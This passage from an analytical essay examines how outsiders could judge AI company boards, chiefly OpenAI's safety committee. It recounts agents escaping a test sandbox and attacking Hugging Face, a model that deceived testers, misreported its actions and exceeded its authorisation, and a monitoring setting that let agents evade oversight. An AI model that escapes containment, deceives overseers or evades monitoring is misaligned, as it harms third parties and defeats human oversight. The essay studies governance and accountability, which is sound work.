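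Kolter may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He also receives the information its directors regularly receive and any other safety information they are given. This protects against managers telling the company's board more than they tell him. It doesn't help if managers withhold information from both boards, in which case the committee has to know what to ask for.

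Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly which decisions need the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". The phrase might cover only the release of a finished model, but a broader reading would also include how staff test a model that nobody plans to release, which became important in July 2026.

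### Directors who sit on both boards

OpenAI's foundation is supposed to control the company, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. If the company's board approved a risky plan, the foundation's board would mostly be reviewing its own members' decision.

Kolter was the only exception until September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He has a vote on the foundation's board, whereas the specialist BP hired after Texas City was only an adviser. The conditions required a second foundation-only director by late October, so the deadline may have prompted the appointment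 as much as the attack on Hugging Face did.

David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined OpenAI's board in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain notes that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Under the California agreement, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

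The report card also lists Adam D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee in 2024, among those with personal shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The stake gives an assessor a reason to ask whether he took part in decisions about slowing development, though it does not show that he has ever favoured speeding it up.

Even the two directors who serve only the foundation have financial considerations. The foundation owns a large share of the company, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) shows how much it is now worth. A long delay to a profitable model could reduce the foundation's grant money. Directors could sincerely argue that the grants also serve the mission, so a rule to consider only the mission does not determine how much risk to accept.

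### The firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Dismissing a chief executive is the clearest power any board has over management, and OpenAI's board used it but could not sustain the decision.

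The law firm WilmerHale investigated the board's removal of Altman, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's findings but not the report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It found that they removed him because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, and that they acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond to their concerns. As with reviews of British boards, the organisation under review decided how much of the findings to publish.

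More came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, took Altman and the company to trial. Ilya Sutskever, a former director and chief scientist of OpenAI, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted. Former chief technology officer Mira Murati said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Courthouse News reports that former board members and an employee described raising concerns about safety processes.

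This testimony and the summary could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. Outside directors rely mostly on executives to tell them whether a model has passed its safety review. If directors stop believing the chief executive, they have a safety problem as well as a trust problem, even if no particular model worries them.

Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. Schizer was assuming that the lawyers' account was true, as expert witnesses often do, so his testimony is not evidence that the incident took place.

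The board's performance is hard to grade on this evidence. Firing a chief executive whom the directors no longer believed was forceful oversight, and far more than the Israeli boards usually attempted. But waiting a year and then acting without a full inquiry was poor process. Outcome bias probably also makes the decision look worse. If the staff had accepted a new chief executive, business schools might now use many of the same facts as an example of a board doing its job.

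The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk had accused them of "stealing the charity", so the jury did not rule on how well the directors had overseen safety.

### The committee chair's testimony

The trial also produced the best evidence about the safety committee. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted by Not For Private Gain). He added that the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back.

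When the restructuring was agreed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has. He testified under oath, and because he did so two months before the Hugging Face attack, he was not defending the committee against criticism of its role in the attack.

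The testimony would be much more useful if it were public how many releases the committee had reviewed by then, which models it delayed, how long the delays lasted, and what changed before release. If the committee had reviewed 20 releases, two formal delays would be 10% of them, four times the rate at which the Israeli boards rejected a chief executive's proposal. If it had reviewed 100, the rate would be slightly lower than theirs. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it asked for delays that caused them little difficulty.

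Taylor's testimony is less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may not have been thinking about oversight, since the question was about research. But the nonprofit's most important power is to stop the company when it has not ensured safety.

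The committee may also lack people to check what managers tell it. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, under an agreement that is not public. Kolter and Christiano can understand a technical report without help, but finding what it leaves out takes more time than most outside directors have.

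### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

An assessor could use OpenAI's published accounts to trace the problem up through the company. The table combines dates from Not For Private Gain, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone).

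| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Models in testing had reached the open internet | An internal team |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | OpenAI's responders, who advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations | The staff involved |
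| July 11 to 13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI's investigators |
| By July 27 | OpenAI was reviewing the incident | The safety committee, according to a spokesperson |

The Safety and Security Committee first appears in the last row of the table. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quotes the company spokesperson as saying that the review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This is the company's description of its own board, and "oversight" could mean anything from weekly questioning to a single briefing. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures.

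*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the model releases on schedule. Marcus wants the board held liable if it does not replace management. But the quoted passage describes warnings only to executives, and Delaware courts hold directors responsible for ignoring warnings only if the warnings reached them.

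The public evidence does not show whether the directors knew of the breakout in May. If they knew and let the tests continue, they handled a serious warning badly. If nobody told them, the main failure was in reporting, as it was at Pike River, though the directors would still have to explain why they had no way of finding out.

The attack also shows a possible gap in the committee's work. The committee's known interventions all concern releases, which come at the end of development, but an internal research model did most of the damage in July, during a test. A committee that examined every release thoroughly could still have missed that model. The October 2025 conditions cover development as well as deployment, so the committee appears to have had the authority to examine internal models, but it is not known whether it regularly did.

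OpenAI admitted that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That caveat is reasonable, since a large company's security staff see many odd events that come to nothing. However, the internal team noticed the models on the internet in May, before anyone had been harmed, and the employees' emails reportedly described the monitoring problem in advance. An assessor could fairly ask why neither the team's discovery nor the emails led to a change, and who above the security team had to approve continued testing.

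Whether directors hear such warnings also depends on how the company treats the people who raise them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the beginning of October, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside research group examining the incident, and that talking to METR had been his job. The three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up.

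Outsiders can't tell who is right. The safety committee could have asked to see the evidence, and an assessor should find out whether it did. Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from reporting problems if nobody independent has confirmed the reasons for it.

### The pauses

On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. After the Hugging Face attack, it also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed certain larger training runs for longer.

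OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the largest paused run had restarted on August 28. The company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The announcements of August 7 and September 1 use "we" for all these decisions and mention neither the board nor the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety staff advises, company leaders decide, and the committee oversees them. Managers may therefore have ordered the pauses and told the committee afterwards, or the committee may have insisted on them. The committee may also have approved the restart, which was arguably the harder decision because the delay had drawbacks by then and the new safeguards were only a few weeks old.

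The committee's oversight can be tested against one deadline without knowing what the committee discussed. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having made the update. The company had announced in August that it would revise the policy, and it had put new safeguards in place. Still, any director could have found that the update was missing by reading the policy, and could have asked about it months before Astra was ready.

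### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its authorisation. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the explanation given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and mentions no role for the committee.

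Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls scrapping Astra 6.1 a "seemingly unilateral decision". He objects to a private company making the choice, so the phrase is not evidence that managers acted without their directors.

Of the events of 2026, this one comes closest to the committee's central power, but it reveals little about how the committee used that power. If Jain's team stopped the release before the committee's review, the committee had nothing to halt. It could still have influenced the decision, because managers tend not to request approval when they expect a refusal. Alternatively, its members might have learned about the deception by asking for more test results, which would match the informal delays Kolter described. Christiano had joined 19 days before the announcement, but nothing published connects him with the decision.

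OpenAI's shelving of a model for safety reasons is good evidence that someone at the company was willing to give up revenue, but it is weak evidence about the board unless the directors' part in the decision is known.

### What investigators and the company may still reveal

Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the commitments in the October 2025 agreements. It found that OpenAI had complied with five and rated eight more "presumed compliant", often because no outsider could check. Compliance with the other seven was doubtful, partial or not yet due. The group could credit OpenAI with honouring the committee's power to delay models only because Kolter had testified in a lawsuit brought by a competitor.

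Officials can demand more information than advocates can. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to the report card. On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safety incidents and safeguards. If those documents include board papers, investigators could learn when the directors first heard about the breakout in May, though they might not publish what they find.

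OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and it had not published one by early September. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to explain what the committee knew before the attack, when it has delayed models and what staff it has. The California agreement doesn't require these details, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

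## Whether any method could assess an AI company board

Several laws and promises now bring outsiders into AI companies. Most of them examine models or safeguards, and none clearly has the job of judging the directors.

### Who wants outside checks

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company should control its models' dangerous behaviour, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, and have an independent outsider do the same. It should also "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive the resulting reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

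The auditor gives its report to the board committee but does not assess the committee. Commonwealth Bank's audit committee was also supposed to receive its auditors' findings, but hardly any of its members asked for the detailed reports. Under the accord, no outsider is responsible for noticing if an AI company's committee does the same.

The accord is voluntary. It sets no common auditor or testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. The accord may still matter in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A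 Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed.

The table compares the accord with the main laws and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Demand | Status in late November 2026 | Outside check | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Whether safety controls work | A committee receives reports and ensures fixes |
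| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Whether the company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Depends on what the company's framework says about directors |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | None required, but companies must describe how they use outsiders | Directors receive employees' anonymous safety reports at least quarterly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports | No assessment of directors |
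| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with EU law | Independent evaluators test models | The supervisory board, or a similar body, shares responsibility for overseeing risk |

Illinois comes closest to requiring a real audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause, which requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance. But the company hires the auditor, so it can presumably choose a different one the following year. If the company's published safety framework says that directors review every major release, the auditor could ask to see the reviews, but there is less to check when a company says less about its directors.

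California's rule on employees' reports is probably more useful for judging a board. Under SB 53, large developers must let staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the report is withheld from that person. Directors can therefore learn of dangers that managers don't mention. The rule also creates a record of what directors received, which an assessor could compare with what they did next.

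### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its risk staff. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

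The evaluators can see far less than employees can. None of them can read Slack, where staff talk to one another, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

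The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also notes that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would be a serious obstacle to assessing a board, because an employee might say that the committee never heard about an issue and the company might not want to confirm it. Apollo could at least disclose that OpenAI had declined to do so.

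Charnock and colleagues recommend going much further than the pilots. They want evaluators to stay continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control what those reports say. They also list board minutes among the documents evaluators might read. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that taking concerns to the board helps only if it is independent and can compel managers to act. Someone would still have to assess whether the board meets those conditions.

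An earlier pilot at Anthropic shows the difference between assessing safeguards and assessing a board. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Changing a single software setting could let an agent's activity escape monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. This is good evidence about Anthropic's engineers, but an outsider can't tell from the episode whether any director heard about the gaps in monitoring or asked how long they had existed. Charnock and colleagues also found no formal procedure in METR's public report for taking a problem higher if the company had refused to fix it.

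### What the published indexes measure

Some outside organisations grade AI companies. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts graded seven companies for the July 2025 edition, which used 33 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, and OpenAI second with a C.

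The governance indicators dealt mainly with each company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Both matter to oversight, but neither shows what directors do. The index used public documents and a questionnaire that companies answered about themselves. For example, when asked about outside tests before a model's release, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private groups. Assessors can check such an answer by asking the testers, but they would have much more trouble checking an answer about whether directors had read the results.

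Wang, Huang and colleagues took a narrower approach and scored 16 companies on how well their public behaviour matched eight promises companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, while the average was 54%. That average is a reason for caution about the new White House accord, since companies had kept, or at least disclosed keeping, only about half of what they promised in 2023.

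The two indexes put different companies first, but both could be right because one grades safety in general and the other grades promises. An investor or a regulator couldn't use either ranking to determine which board oversees risk best.

Nobody seems to have tested either index against later incidents. OpenAI ranked first on one and second on the other, and the following year its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has also disclosed containment failures. High scores could still be informative, because these companies run some of the most capable agents, and a company that discloses more will tend to have both a higher score and more known incidents. With only seven companies, an index would need an almost perfect record to be convincing. If three of the seven later had serious incidents, they would be the three with the lowest grades one time in 35 by luck alone.

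### Using the older methods on an AI company

Every method for judging other boards could also be used on an AI developer's board, but access would be a problem for most of these methods.

| Evidence | Access needed | Who would grant it | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' own answers | Frank interviews or questionnaires | The directors | Who feels unable to question managers | Directors can't report what nobody told them |
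| Hired reviewer | Papers, interviews and a meeting | The board | How directors discuss risk together | The board chooses the reviewer and the summary |
| Supervisor | Internal records over several years | Lawmakers | Whether directors get known problems fixed | Supervisors may act late and keep findings secret |
| Academic observer | Recordings or full minutes | The board | What directors ask and how managers answer | Boards that agree may be unusual |
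| Company disclosures | Published documents | Nobody | Committees and formal powers | The company decides what to leave out |
| Index | Published documents and a survey | The company, for the survey | Differences between companies' policies | Openness can look like safety |
| Disaster inquiry | Documents and sworn evidence | A government | Where a warning stopped | Investigators know how the story ended |
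| Lawsuit | Minutes, board papers and testimony | A judge | Whether directors had a reporting system | Most cases settle, and lawyers shape the minutes |

The methods at the bottom of the table can force a company to hand over evidence, but they usually start after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general tried one of them in November by suing OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations are unproven, but if the case continues, the state may obtain board papers that no evaluator has seen.

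Supervision could begin before a disaster, but no authority seems to examine an AI developer's board continuously, the way supervisors examine a bank's.

### Why AI boards are harder to assess

The most practical difficulty is how quickly AI companies change. Large British companies have an outside board review every three years. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor the next month. By the time a reviewer had interviewed everyone and presented a report, the company might have changed its models, its tests and some of the people who ran them.

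Directors also have trouble checking what they read. The board of the chemical company with the overdue relief valves can ask how many are overdue, and the answer means much the same to everyone. But a model's score on a dangerous task depends on how the testers ran the test. OpenAI explains in its guidance on outside evaluations that the software around a model during a test can materially change the result, and that a standard setup can make the model look less capable than it is. A director who sees a reassuring score therefore needs to know what the testers tried and what they left out. A few directors, such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano at OpenAI, could work this out for themselves, but most boards have no one who could.

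Experts who agree on the test results may still disagree about the risk. Chemical engineers would mostly agree on what happens when a chlorine tank bursts, but AI researchers disagree about whether a catastrophe is plausible. An assessor who thinks it isn't would regard a delayed release as a waste of money, while one who thinks it is likely might fault the board for approving any release. An assessor could more fairly ask whether directors heard the best arguments on both sides and could explain the reasons for their decision.

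Ownership also limits what outsiders can see. A private company sends no proxy statement to public investors, and no stock exchange requires its board to evaluate itself. Its shareholders are often early investors and employees who want the business to grow. Google and Meta have public shareholders, but their directors also oversee large advertising businesses, so a general statement about risk may contain little about AI.

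Some secrecy is justified. Publishing details of a weakness in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it before engineers fix it. There is also a legal risk, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because courts may find it easier to demand minutes that a company has shared with an evaluator. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of releases a company's safety committee reviewed last year.

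### A sample of decisions and incidents

A better assessment could combine a supervisor's access with the method of tracing problems through a company. It might work as follows:

1. A public authority appoints an assessor for three years, and the company pays the authority. The company can complain about the assessor but can't dismiss or replace them.
2. Before looking at any cases, the authority decides which kinds of decision and incident directors should hear about.
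3. The assessor picks cases at random from complete lists of releases, internal uses of new models, restarted training runs and incidents.
4. One team finds the earliest record of what staff knew, follows the matter up to the directors, and collects what they asked and decided. It removes the outcome from the file.
5. Two other assessors read each file separately and judge whether directors learned the important facts in time, whether they questioned them, and whether anything changed as a result.
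6. The first team returns six months later to see whether the change lasted.
7. The authority publishes the results, with the number of cases on which the two assessors disagreed. It can hold back security details until the company has fixed the problem.

Removing the outcome reduces hindsight bias, although nobody could disguise the attack on Hugging Face. Including releases that went well also helps, since a board can poorly oversee a model that turns out to be harmless.

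An internal audit team could do some of this work year-round. The White House accord already calls for an internal team to check the controls, and internal auditors know where the company keeps its records. At Commonwealth Bank, they identified the money laundering problem years before the outside inquiry did. But they can't easily judge directors who ignore them. The safety committee should therefore appoint the head of internal audit and set that person's pay, and the outside assessor should repeat some of the team's traces from the beginning.

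Technical evaluators could supply some of the best cases. When METR finds a flaw in a company's monitoring, the finding is dated and comes from outside the company, so managers can't later claim that nobody had noticed. The assessor could follow that finding to the board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Tracing the findings would show how much influence they had.

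### How well the sample would work

Suppose a developer had 80 incidents serious enough for its safety committee, the number California alleges at OpenAI, and 20 of them never reached the committee. An assessor who traced ten of the 80, chosen at random, would find at least one of the 20 about 95% of the time. Tracing ten incidents is manageable, and even a company with thousands of employees could not easily hide a failure that common.

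A single trace could also show whether OpenAI's safety committee heard about the May breakout before the attack on Hugging Face. The assessor would ask for everything the committee received in the weeks between the two events. A vague line about "unexpected test behaviour" would suggest that somebody had softened the warning before it reached the committee.

However, the method would be a poor way to detect an incident in time to stop it. The attack began only 46 days after the breakout was discovered on May 26. An assessor who came once a year on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of arriving in that period, and might then have picked other incidents to examine. Charnock and colleagues' case for permanent evaluators is much stronger for preventing an accident than for judging a board, where a yearly sample may be enough.

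Companies could also learn to pass the assessment without overseeing risk any better. The easiest way would be to send directors a report of every incident, in so many pages that nobody could read them all. The second group of assessors should therefore ask whether a busy director would have noticed the important fact. This is a matter of judgment, and the assessors are likely to disagree about it.

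Staff might also write less down. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations where evaluators can't see them. Three members of OpenAI's safety staff lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, which gives their former colleagues a reason to be careful, whoever was right. An assessor could look for missing incidents by interviewing randomly chosen employees and comparing what they say with the company's log and the anonymous reports that California requires. This would not work under the terms of OpenAI's current pilots, because the assessor could not read staff messages or speak freely to people the company had not approved.

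The law is another obstacle, because an assessor whom the company can't dismiss would probably require new legislation at most developers other than OpenAI. For OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware might be able to negotiate such an assessment, since they have already imposed conditions on its structure. The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, but its committee clause would not by itself create such an assessor.

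### Why critics might not believe the result

Some critics would reject even this assessment because too few people are both qualified and independent. The people who understand the most advanced models have often worked for AI companies, hope to work for them or need their cooperation. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, but an auditor that might one day join its client is in an awkward position. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent when OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes are real.

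Having a public authority appoint evaluators, and requiring them to wait before joining a developer, would reduce these conflicts but not remove them. The authority would still be hiring from the same small group, and politics could affect its choice. However, a board's assessor does not need to be an AI researcher. Much of the work is finding documents, interviewing people and noticing when a number has disappeared from a report. Accountants, accident investigators and bank examiners already know how to do this, though they would need technical help to decide which facts mattered.

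A more serious criticism is that even good technical help may not be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, said the field lacked "good approaches" for understanding what large groups of AI agents are doing. His team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. If investigators with six days on site can't be sure what the agents were doing, an assessor can hardly tell whether directors were given the whole truth.

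An assessor who claimed to certify that an AI company was safe would have no good answer to this. The sample shows only whether directors received what staff already knew. Staff knew about the breakout in May without understanding everything the agents could do, and an assessor could establish whether the committee knew about it too.

The public may also read more into an assessment than it claims. Carillion used a private review to state in its annual report that its board was "highly effective", and an AI company with a good result would be tempted to do the same just before a risky release. The authority should therefore refuse to publish an overall grade. It should publish specific findings instead, such as "Seven of the ten incidents reached directors within a month, and they asked for changes in two", which are harder to use in advertising and which the next assessor can check.
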